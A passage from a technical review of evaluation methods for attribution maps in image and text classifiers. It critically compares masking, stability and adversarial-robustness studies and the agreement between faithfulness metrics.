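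When Wang and colleagues measured how much each region of an image helps an attack, they avoided this by computing a new attack for every combination of regions they tested. They also split whole-image attacks into groups of cooperating pixels. On ordinary networks, only 56 to 69% of the groups lay mainly on the object, even though the images were cropped to the object, and the groups often did not match any part a person would recognise.

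Many groups also worked by adding evidence for the wrong class. In attacks that tried to turn other objects into birds, 32 to 44% of the groups mainly lowered the score of the true class, and the rest mainly raised the score for "bird". These proportions may differ for AIM's attack, which has no chosen target. Still, an adversarial fill doesn't have to hide the original evidence, which is what masking is meant to do.

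Recomputing the attack for every marked set would remove the mismatch, but with ten masking levels, two orders and nine rankings, each image would need 180 attacks instead of one. Researchers could do this for a small sample of images and see whether the ranking of methods changes.

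## Attacked explanations and adversarially trained networks

An attacker can also change the attribution map without changing the prediction. If a tiny change to the image completely changes the map, the network may be the cause, even though the attribution method seems unreliable. Similarly, when researchers compare the maps of ordinary and adversarially trained networks, a better score could come from either the map or the network.

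### Changing the map but not the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, worried about a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. For an image $x$ with map $I(x)$, their attack searches for

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and an unchanged prediction},$$

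where $D$ measures how much the map has changed. One version lowers the scores of the top-ranked pixels, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a targeted version concentrates the scores in a region that the attacker chooses. The search resembles PGD. It takes 300 small steps that increase $D$, then returns the step with the largest change among those that kept the prediction.

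In a photograph of a lorry, the targeted attack moved the highlighted area to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". Ghorbani and colleagues also tested random noise on 512 ImageNet photographs. Randomly raising or lowering each value by 8 colour levels left an average overlap of less than 30% between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after. This held for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP. The deliberate attacks did far more damage. Random noise barely altered the overall shape of the maps, so much of the overlap lost to noise probably came from nearby pixels replacing one another in the top 1,000.

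Each map can still be accurate for its own image, so Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the attribution methods are broken. When an attack adds a small perturbation $\delta$ to an image, the gradient changes, to first order, by $H\delta$, where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the class score. A linear model has no curvature, so no attack can change its gradient map.

Suppose a model's score is the larger of two pixel values, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$. At (0.51, 0.50) the gradient map marks only the first pixel, and at (0.50, 0.51) it marks only the second. The map changes completely between these two inputs, but it is correct for both.

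### Max-sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this kind of instability into a score. If $\Phi(f, x)$ is the map for network $f$ and image $x$, then max-sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(f,x') - \Phi(f,x)\rVert,$$

and lower is better. Researchers usually estimate it by random sampling. *NoiseGrad* (2021), for instance, draws ten altered copies of each image, with every value within 0.2 of the original, and takes the largest change in the map. Ten copies can easily miss the worst case, so the estimate is only a lower bound.

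Since stability alone doesn't make a map faithful, Yeh and colleagues added a second score, infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,x) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\big(u^{\top}\Phi(f,x) - (f(x) - f(x-u))\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $u$ is a large random change to the image. The map predicts how much the output will fall when $u$ is subtracted, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction.

Infidelity and max-sensitivity can improve together. On handwritten digits, averaging gradients with SmoothGrad lowered max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. But on ImageNet, the map with by far the lowest infidelity (0.04) was also the least stable, with the highest max-sensitivity (1.33). Its low infidelity is expected, because Yeh and colleagues designed it to minimise that score.

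Yeh and colleagues also found that adversarially training the network lowers both scores for gradient maps. The attribution method does not change, so the improvement comes from the network.

### Comparing only images that the network treats alike

Kiourti and colleagues want a stability score that does not depend on how well the network resists attacks. They object that earlier measures treat two images as similar when their pixel values are close, even if the network responds to them very differently. In one of their examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each value made the network misclassify about half the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. Ghorbani and colleagues' attack discards copies whose prediction changes, but the max-sensitivity formula does not. Even when the predicted class stays the same, the network's score for that class may have changed a lot.

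They therefore add a condition on the output. If $F_y(x)$ is the logit of the predicted class, the images similar to $x$ are

$$\mathcal{S} = \big\{\tilde{x} : |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta,\ \lVert\tilde{x}-x\rVert_2 \le \rho\big\}.$$

Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average change in the map over such images:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\rVert_2\big],$$

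where $g$ is the attribution method and lower is better.

To find similar images, they train a separate generative adversarial network for each original. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from about 1,500 identical copies of the original. This competition keeps the generated images close to the original. Additional loss terms favor images that change the class logit but not the predicted class. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

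Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a bad network on each of three datasets, stopping the bad one after one or two passes through the data. The good and bad networks reached accuracies of 99% and 69% on handwritten digits, 84% and 57% on CIFAR-10, and 94.5% and 76.5% on chest X-rays. An earlier sensitivity measure ranked the attribution methods differently on the good and bad networks. Integrated Gradients came last on the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the bad one. Robustness-S scores also differed substantially between good and bad networks. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both networks for every dataset.

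A consistent order is encouraging, but there are less flattering explanations for it. The OSR formula doesn't normalise the maps, so halving every score in a map halves its OSR without changing which pixels rank highest. Unless researchers rescale the maps first, a method that produces small numbers will look stable on any network. (Ghorbani and colleagues avoided this by making the scores in each map add up to 1.)

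The condition on the output is also loose. The examples use $\delta = 5$. If the other logits stay fixed, lowering a class's logit by 5 reduces its probability from 99% to about 40%, so the network's confidence can differ greatly between images that count as "similar".

Requiring similar outputs excludes cases where the network reaches a different answer, but even a tighter limit would not exclude cases where it reaches the same answer in a different way. In the example with two pixels, the output is exactly 0.51 at both points, so they count as similar under any $\delta$. OSR would still penalise the gradient map for changing, although the model depends on a different pixel at each point.

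Kiourti and colleagues' results give another reason not to treat OSR as a measure of faithfulness. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method by OSR but did worst on a separate fidelity test, which correlates the summed scores of random pixel sets with the drop in output when those pixels are removed. Integrated Gradients was less stable than SmoothGrad but did better on fidelity.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, doubt that stability can be attributed to the model or the method alone. For three networks trained to classify chest X-rays, they measured how much the area highlighted in the explanation maps before fine-tuning overlapped with the area highlighted afterward. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

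| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable maps with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, which is an overstatement because ResNet50V2 has the least stable maps with both methods. Some of the instability therefore seems to depend on the network, but a claim that one of the top two networks has more stable explanations needs to name the attribution method.

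### Are adversarially trained networks easier to explain?

Gradient maps from networks that resist attacks tend to be less speckled and to follow the object more closely. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) argues that this is a general property of such networks, not merely a side effect of adversarial training.

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, tested whether other attribution methods benefit too. They applied nine attribution methods to 12 networks. Ten were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five network designs, and the other two were ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which mixes real and adversarial images. They used 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each design.

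The table gives some of the results for ResNet-50. The pointing game counts a map as correct if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that people drew around the object. The deletion and insertion scores are averages over attribution methods.

| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 76.15% | 56.25% |
| Average confidence | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Pointing game, gradient | 64.50% | 86.15% |
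| Pointing game, Grad-CAM | 91.95% | 91.95% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.727 | 0.496 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.108 | 0.057 |

With adversarial training, gradient maps improved greatly in the pointing game, but Grad-CAM maps did not improve. If the training mainly made the network rely more on the object, Grad-CAM maps would probably have improved somewhat too, though they had little room to do so. The pointing game also measures plausibility, because it assumes that the network uses the object.

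Deletion favours the adversarially trained version of all five network designs, while insertion favours the ordinary version of all five. Nourelahi and colleagues attribute this disagreement to confidence. A network that starts with a confidence of 0.56 has less area under both curves than one that starts at 0.89, regardless of the explanation map, and a smaller area counts as better on deletion but worse on insertion. Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88.

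The AdvProp results support this explanation. The AdvProp networks resist attacks better than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but they are about as confident as the ordinary ResNet-50, at 0.90 and 0.91. Their deletion scores are 0.121 and 0.112, slightly worse than the ordinary network's.

A rough correction is to divide each score by the network's average confidence. For ResNet-50, this gives insertion scores of 0.82 for the ordinary network and 0.89 for the adversarially trained one, and deletion scores of 0.12 and 0.10. With this correction, the adversarially trained version does better on insertion for all five designs and on deletion for four, so most of the contradiction disappears. This doesn't prove that the adversarially trained networks have better maps, since the networks may also differ in how they respond to grey pixels.

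### The same problem in text classifiers

Differences in how models respond to masking can be large even when the models are equally accurate. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, compared two common language models, BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned to classify text. They masked words in the order given by Integrated Gradients until the predicted class changed. If text $k$ has $N_k$ words and its class changes after $C_k$ of them, the score over $K$ texts is

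$$\mathrm{Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{C_k}{N_k}.$$

Higher is supposedly better, and a text whose class never changes contributes 0.

BERT and RoBERTa classified Wikipedia comments as toxic or harmless almost equally well, but BERT's fidelity was 30.4% and RoBERTa's was 11.8%. RoBERTa kept the same prediction for 86% of the comments no matter how many words were masked, compared with 9% for BERT. RoBERTa's behaviour is arguably more sensible, because about 91% of the comments are harmless and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic.

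For comments whose prediction did change, the published figures imply that the change came after removing an average of about 16% of the words for RoBERTa and about 67% for BERT. RoBERTa would get the higher score on those comments. The overall gap therefore seems to come mostly from how each model classifies a nearly blank comment, which is very weak evidence about the explanations.

Masking more words can also move a prediction back towards its original value. In one positive film review, masking the three top-ranked words lowered the probability of "positive" from 99% to 72%, but masking two more raised it to 95%. Crothers and colleagues found that masking shifted both models' internal representations away from those of ordinary texts, by a different amount in each model.

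Crothers and colleagues also retrained the models on adversarial texts and found no consistent effect on fidelity. BERT's fidelity on unaltered film reviews stayed near its original 49%, whereas on another collection of online comments it rose from 10% to between 32% and 81%, depending on the attack used in training. They propose calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking". They still consider such scores meaningful for comparing explanations of one model, but advise against using them to decide which of two models is easier to interpret.

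### Contradictions on a single network

Deletion and insertion rank explanation methods differently even when the network is fixed. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) ranked six attribution methods on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. On an ordinary ResNet-18, Integrated Gradients came first on deletion and last on insertion, while Grad-CAM came last on deletion and first on insertion. The rank correlation between the published deletion and insertion rankings of all six methods is −0.83 on this network, and −0.89 and −0.71 on the study's two other networks. Confidence can't explain this disagreement, because every method in a ranking is tested on the same network.

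Nielsen and colleagues computed Grad-CAM from the first convolutional layer, whereas researchers normally use the last, so these maps may not resemble the usual ones. This limits what the result shows about Grad-CAM, but the reversal for Integrated Gradients doesn't depend on the choice of layer.

Their alternative, EvalAttAI, removes no pixels. It repeatedly adds a faint copy of the map $a$ to the image,

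$$x_{s+1} = x_s + 0.1\,a,$$

and measures how fast accuracy falls. On this test, only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently beat random noise. When the map is the gradient of the loss, though, adding it to the image is simply a gradient attack, so the test favours gradients much as Robustness-S does.

Nielsen and colleagues found no general advantage for robust networks, but theirs were not adversarially trained, so this result does not necessarily conflict with that of Nourelahi and colleagues. One network was trained on noisy images, and the other was a Bayesian network, which represents its weights as probability distributions. The Bayesian network did best with the plain gradient, but none did best across all attribution methods and datasets.

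### Why the gradient maps look cleaner

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, offer a geometric explanation for the cleaner gradient maps of adversarially trained networks. "Normal" here means perpendicular to a decision boundary, which separates the images that a network assigns to one class from those it assigns to another. In a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient is perpendicular to the only boundary, so it gives the most direct way to change the prediction.

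A deep network with the usual ReLU units is linear only within small regions, and its boundary consists of many flat pieces. The gradient at an image may be perpendicular to the extension of some distant piece that has little to do with the nearest one. Adversarial training smooths the boundary, which makes this mismatch smaller. Formally, suppose the gradient map changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance around $x$. Let $x'$ be the nearest boundary point, provided it lies within that neighbourhood, and $n$ the boundary's perpendicular vector there. Then

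$$\lVert n - \nabla f(x)\rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

Wang and colleagues checked this on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, using several attacks to find a boundary point near each one. The average distance between the gradient at the photograph and the gradient at its boundary point was 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones.

This comparison is limited because the distance between two gradients depends on their lengths as well as their directions. Two perpendicular gradients of length 6 are about 8.5 apart, while two of length 0.3 are about 0.4 apart. Adversarial training tends to shrink gradients, so the distance could fall without any improvement in alignment. Measuring the angle between the gradients would isolate the difference in direction.

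Another of their results complicates the explanation. Computing an ordinary network's gradient at the nearest boundary left the share of attribution inside the object's box at 47%, although it should have raised the share if agreement with that boundary makes a map cleaner. Wang and colleagues respond that a single boundary piece is not enough. Their better method runs Integrated Gradients from the boundary point to the image, which takes in several nearby pieces. It raised the share from 50% with ordinary Integrated Gradients to 54%. The same method reached 74% on an adversarially trained network, so the network made a much larger difference than the choice of starting point.

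### Masking misleading backgrounds

Some recent work uses robustness to unusual photographs as evidence for an explanation. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) train a mask generator and a ResNet-18 classifier together. The generator marks the regions to keep, and random noise with the same average and spread as the image replaces the rest. The classifier learns from both masked and complete images.

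They tested it on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that mislead classifiers, such as one of a dragonfly on a patterned chair. They also cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto ten unrelated scenes.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 70.22% | 1.98% | 57.23% |
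| Formby and colleagues, complete images | 69.76% | 1.87% | 57.31% |
| Formby and colleagues, masked images | 68.02% | 2.09% | 59.97% |

The gain on ImageNet-A is about eight photographs, which could be due to chance. The more interesting gain of 2.7 points on swapped backgrounds comes from masking, since the jointly trained classifier gained almost nothing on complete images. The masks apparently hide some of the background that would otherwise mislead the classifier.

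However, higher accuracy is not evidence that a mask explains the original prediction. The ordinary network misclassifies one test image, of a jay on a beach, as "sea lion". A faithful map of that prediction would presumably mark the beach. Formby and colleagues' mask suppresses much of the background, and their classifier correctly labels the image "jay". The mask helped correct the mistake but would be a poor explanation of why the ordinary network made it.

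The masks are more plausible as explanations of the jointly trained classifier's predictions on masked images, because that classifier sees only what the masks leave visible. Formby and colleagues therefore claim only that the visible regions are sufficient for the prediction, and warn against reading them as a complete account of the decision. Even so, the visible pixels may not be sufficient by themselves, because the generator sees the whole photograph and could encode the class in the mask's shape, as L2X did in the position of a single pixel. One test would be to apply each mask to a photograph of a different class and see whether the classifier's prediction matches the visible pixels or the class for which the mask was generated.

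## How far the tasks agree on which method is best

Two tests can rank attribution methods differently because their scores are noisy, because they use different settings (such as the fill value), or because they measure different things. Running several tests on the same maps helps separate these causes. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), using statistics from psychology, where researchers also have to judge tests without ground truth.

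### Agreement from image to image

Inter-rater reliability is normally the degree to which different examiners agree. Tomsett and colleagues treat each image as an examiner that ranks the attribution methods. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which Gomez and Mouchère later used too. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

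The comparison covered four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using one small convolutional network. Two of the three scores came from masking up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, either most relevant first (MoRF) or least relevant first (LeRF). The third came from masking one pixel at a time and correlating the change in output with that pixel's attribution. The table gives alpha for each score.

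| Score | Mean-colour fill | Random colours | Mean-colour fill, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

All the values are far below 0.65, and the highest owes something to the edge detector, which MoRF consistently ranks low.

A low alpha is less damning than it sounds, though. Suppose a test compares only two methods, and the first wins on a share $p$ of a large set of images. Then

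$$\alpha_K = (2p-1)^2.$$

If one method beats another on 60% of images, alpha is only 0.04, and even at 90% it is only 0.64. Yet with 10,000 images, a 60% win rate makes it almost certain which method wins more often, and the average scores in this experiment had very narrow confidence intervals. The low alphas therefore show that a benchmark can't reliably predict which map is best for a single new image, but they don't show that the average ranking would change with a new set of images.

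*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) inadvertently shows that high agreement isn't enough either. Its tests use square mosaics of four unmasked photographs, two from a target class and two from other classes, and check where the map's scores fall. One measure, precision, is the share of positive relevance that falls on the target photographs. With ResNet-50, precision's alpha across eight methods was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars, 0.71 for mosaics from all ImageNet classes, and 0.25 for mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog.

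Another measure, sensitivity, is the positive share of the relevance on the target photographs. On the mountain dogs, where Fresz and colleagues expected near-random results, sensitivity had an alpha of 0.98. A likely reason is that some methods produce hardly any negative scores, so their sensitivity is high wherever they put the positive ones. The ranking is almost perfectly consistent, but it is weak evidence of whether the maps are right.

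### How much the fill value matters

Changing the fill changed which method ranked first in Tomsett and colleagues' MoRF test. The gradient multiplied by the pixel values ranked first with the mean colour, and SHAP ranked first with random colours. In LeRF order, the ranking was the same with both fills.

Gevaert and colleagues checked this more broadly, with eight image collections and three fills. For each attribution method, they calculated the correlation between two versions of a score, which measures how closely the versions agreed about which images had better maps. They then averaged the correlations over methods. The table gives some of these averages for ImageNet. IROF is a deletion test that masks whole segments of the image instead of individual pixels.

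| Test | Mean colour and blur | Mean colour and random values | Blur and random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (MoRF) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| IROF (MoRF) | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Insertion, most relevant first | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Insertion with random values stands out. Gevaert and colleagues change at most 15% of the pixels, so deletion leaves most of the photograph intact, while insertion leaves at least 85% of the image as fill. It makes sense that the choice of fill matters more for insertion.

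They conclude that different fills mostly give redundant information, and recommend choosing one suitable fill instead of running them all. That goes a little too far, because these correlations compare scores across images, not across attribution methods. Suppose one test gives method A scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on three images and method B scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and another test swaps the two methods' scores. For each method, the tests agree perfectly about which images score higher, but they disagree about which method is better. Something similar happened in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, where the MoRF scores for the two fills had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77, but a different method scored best with each fill.

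### MoRF against LeRF

Internal consistency is how closely scores meant to measure the same thing agree. Tomsett and colleagues found little of it, as their MoRF and LeRF rankings were roughly opposite. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, did best in LeRF order, while the gradient multiplied by the pixel values came last.

Some of this conflict seems to come from the tests' settings. Painting every pixel along an edge with the mean colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves it visible, so maps that mark edges do badly in MoRF order. They do well in LeRF order because the first pixels removed come from flat areas that contain little information. Signed maps have a different problem, since LeRF removes their most negative pixels first. They did worse than random overall, but better than random on about 1,600 images that the network classified less confidently.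 ROAD's fill also brought the two orders closer together on CIFAR-10.

The correlations across images suggest another cause. Both scores measure how far the network's confidence falls, and a large fall is good in MoRF order but bad in LeRF order. For SHAP, the two scores had a correlation of 0.77, so images on which its maps did well by one score tended to be images on which they did badly by the other. The network probably loses confidence easily on some images, no matter which parts are removed. The MoRF scores of different attribution methods were also correlated, by 0.47 to 0.67 on average, as expected if each score depends partly on the image rather than the map.

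Gevaert and colleagues found strong negative correlations between the MoRF and LeRF versions of the same test and suggest running only one to save time. But these correlations also reflect differences between images, so they could arise because the image affects both scores. Most other pairs of scores in the study had low correlations, which Gevaert and colleagues take as a sign that the scores measure different properties.

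### Eleven faithfulness scores

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) directly compares the rankings of attribution methods. Its benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 methods and 20 scores on photographs, 3D scans and point clouds, for a total of 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the scores are meant to measure faithfulness. The table gives some ranks out of 17, combined over three image collections and three networks. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT over many baselines, and Score-CAM is similar to Grad-CAM but uses masking instead of gradients.

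| Method | Deletion | Insertion | IROF | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Gradient | 9 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Grad-CAM | 12 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Score-CAM | 13 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 14 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 12 | 10 |

For the 14 methods that work on all three networks, the published ranks correlate at 0.82 between deletion and insertion, 0.65 between IROF and ROAD, and −0.36 between deletion and ROAD. The coarse maps of Grad-CAM and its relatives explain much of this disagreement. IROF removes whole regions, so it probably gives higher scores to maps that mark compact areas, as ROAD seems to. The disagreement seems to come more from differences in what the tests measure than from noise.

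The agreement between deletion and insertion is surprising, since Nielsen and colleagues found that the two scores gave nearly opposite rankings of six methods on CIFAR-10. Agreement between scores seems to depend on the methods and settings studied. Klein and colleagues also found that VarGrad, which did very well in ROAR, did not substantially improve faithfulness. LATEC does not include Robustness-S. On that test, SHAP did no better than random on ImageNet, despite its excellent deletion score.

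Across all eleven faithfulness scores, a method's rank on ResNet-50 had an average standard deviation of 3.35, compared with just under 4 for random ranks. Klein and colleagues also tested, for each method and setting, whether the ranks were significantly closer together than random ones. On average, they were in 44% of cases, from every case for Expected Gradients to none for occlusion, which slides a patch over the image and records the change in output. Each test used only eleven ranks, so it could easily miss moderate agreement.

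The benchmark's three complexity scores, which measure how concise a map is, agreed in every case. Grad-CAM and attention maps scored as complex, although they looked more localised and less noisy to Klein and colleagues. All three scores treat pixels separately, so a few scattered pixels score better than one compact patch, and the agreement between the scores may just reflect this shared flaw.

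### Stronger agreement on documents

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) found more agreement among faithfulness scores for models that read documents such as forms, receipts and letters. Across eight datasets and four models, the area over the MoRF curve had strong rank correlations with four other scores: the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves, a sufficiency score, and two scores that correlate attributions with changes in output. Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of features and compares the change in output with the sum of the removed features' attributions, correlated moderately with these scores (about 0.5 to 0.65).

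The difference from LATEC likely has several causes. Saifullah and colleagues first combined every explanation into scores for whole words and image patches, which removes much of the contrast between coarse and fine maps. They also measured which fills disturbed the models least and used those throughout. Some of their scores overlap, since the area between the curves is calculated partly from the MoRF curve.

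Occlusion was the most faithful method, whereas in LATEC it ranked anywhere from 2nd to 16th. It measures what happens when words or patches are replaced with a fill, and many of the tests made the same replacement with the same fill, so this result follows partly from the design of the tests. It is still a good reason to use occlusion to study how the model responds to that fill.

### Scores that are mostly noise

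In *DocXEval*, monotonicity and infidelity did not correlate with the other faithfulness scores. Monotonicity can only be 0 or 1. Slight noise in the curve is enough to make it 0, and it was 0 most of the time. Infidelity was nearly identical for all methods except the two based on attention. Neither score could distinguish between most of the methods, so the lack of correlation doesn't show that they measure a different aspect of faithfulness.

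Gevaert and colleagues measured noise directly by calculating sensitivity-n 100 times for each of 256 images. On large photographs, the value varied a lot between repeats, because 100 random sets of pixels are a tiny sample of all the possible sets. Removing random segments instead of individual pixels gave much more stable values. Of all these experiments, this one isolates noise most clearly, because only the random draws changed between repeats.

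In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) computed a similar score, faithfulness correlation, for 13 attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used one convolutional network and seven networks from the vision transformer family. The average scores were all between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test showed no consistent difference between methods across the networks ($p = 0.57$).

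Their settings explain much of this. For each image, they removed 20 random sets of 224 pixels, each less than half a percent of the image. With 20 pairs of completely unrelated numbers, the correlation has a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{20-1}} \approx 0.23,$$

and the standard deviations that Nishankar and colleagues report for single images are roughly 0.22 to 0.25. The score for one image is therefore almost pure noise. Averaging over 1,000 images should reduce the error to about 0.007, so some differences between methods on a given network look too large to be chance. But they point in different directions on different networks. Grad-CAM++, for instance, scored 0.085 on one network and −0.041 on another. The test result shows that no method won consistently, but repeated runs with new random sets would be needed to tell how much of the variation is noise.

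### Does the winner change with the dataset or the network?

It is hard to tell how far the tasks agree by comparing results between papers, because the papers use different datasets and networks. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) lists the choices in earlier work, which range from GoogLeNet on ImageNet to VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, and finds that few studies looked at consistency. It proposes Meta-Rank, a benchmark with standard settings.

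Gevaert and colleagues found that results from one dataset often don't carry over to another. On ImageNet, DeepLIFT SHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60 to 80% of images by most scores. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT, which takes much less computation, did better on most images by almost every score. The two datasets also used different networks, so the images may not be the only cause. The researchers used the same network design for the digits and for small pictures of clothing, which makes that comparison cleaner. Most methods did better than a random baseline on the digits, but Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and several others did much worse on the clothing.

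Klein and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that rankings usually stay similar across datasets and networks. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because LATEC compares datasets within one type of data, and Gevaert and colleagues also saw fewer differences among their three collections of large photographs. When Klein and colleagues changed the type of data, the rankings changed a lot. LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank on images and the best on point clouds. Expected Gradients, which they recommend as a first choice, ranked second on images but near the middle on point clouds.

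Klein and colleagues say Grad-CAM and its relatives are an exception because they vary more between networks, and two other studies support this. In Fresz and colleagues' mosaic test, LIME had the best average precision on ResNet-50 but only the fifth best on VGG-11, where Grad-CAM came first. In Nishankar and colleagues' pointing game, Grad-CAM's top pixel fell inside the object's box on 98% of images with ResNet-50 but on only 55% with EfficientViT-B2, a transformer whose form of attention needs less computation. A random pixel would fall inside the box about 60% of the time.

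For the pointing game, the average rank correlation between pairs of networks was 0.35. Part of the disagreement may come from near-ties, since most methods scored at least 92% on ResNet-50 and tiny differences could decide their order. The pointing game measures plausibility, so this correlation doesn't show how far masking results transfer.

### People in place of the classifier

A few researchers have asked people to classify partly hidden images. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (2021) bases its test on Peekaboom, an online game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture until a partner can guess what it shows. If an attribution map is used to choose which parts to uncover, the game becomes an insertion test with a person as the classifier. On two datasets, the crowd's results differed from the automatic scores.

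*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) compared automatic scores with psychophysical experiments, which measure how people respond to controlled changes in what they see. The automatic scores did not rank the attribution methods consistently or reflect how useful the explanations were to people. The experiments with people gave a more robust comparison. A later paper, *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021), reaches the same conclusion and advises against relying only on automatic scores.

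This mismatch isn't evidence that the automatic scores are wrong. If a network recognises the cabbage butterfly by its leaf, uncovering the leaf first helps the network but not a person. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* nevertheless treats the crowd's results as the ground truth for judging automatic scores. That is reasonable for choosing maps that help people recognise what an image shows, but not for testing faithfulness.

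## Why researchers disagree about which task is valid

Noise, unnatural images and failed attacks explain some of the disagreement between tasks, but two tasks can disagree even without them. Suppose a model computes the score 3a + b + 2c from three features, a, b and c, and answers "yes" when the score is above zero. For the input a = 0, b = 4, c = 1, the score is 6, so the answer is "yes".

| | a | b | c |
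|---|---|---|---|
| Value in this input | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Drop in score after setting the feature to 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Smallest change to the feature that brings the score to 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Score after setting the feature to 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 |

A deletion test with a fill value of 0 ranks b first, c second and a last. Attacking one feature at a time gives the opposite order, because the model weights a most heavily and changing a by only 2 brings the score to zero. Both results are correct, because b contributes most to this score compared with an input of zeros, while the score is most sensitive to a.

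With a fill value of 2, the scores become 12, 4 and 8, so only replacing b lowers the score. If the researcher counts changes in either direction, a moves from last place to first. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites earlier work in which the deletion and insertion rankings of six attribution methods also changed with the fill value.

Retraining can give yet another answer. Suppose c is a quarter of b in every example. A new model trained without b can compute 3a + 6c, which always equals the old score, so removing b does not reduce accuracy. b would therefore count as unimportant under ROAR, although it supplied 4 of the 6 points in the original model's score.

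Each task therefore measures a different kind of importance, and much of the dispute is about which kind an attribution map ought to show.

### The main positions

Some researchers, such as the NeurIPS reviewer who criticised ROAR, think a valid test must run the model being explained, not a retrained substitute. The drawback is that this model responds unpredictably to masked images. Rong and colleagues try to reduce this problem by changing how the masked pixels are filled in, and Hase and colleagues by training the model on masked inputs.

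*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated set of changes to the input and the model's training covered changes of that kind. Under this definition, masking is not a valid test of an ordinary photo classifier, which was not trained on masked images. Gradients fail the definition because sensitivity to a tiny change need not predict the effect of the larger changes people have in mind.

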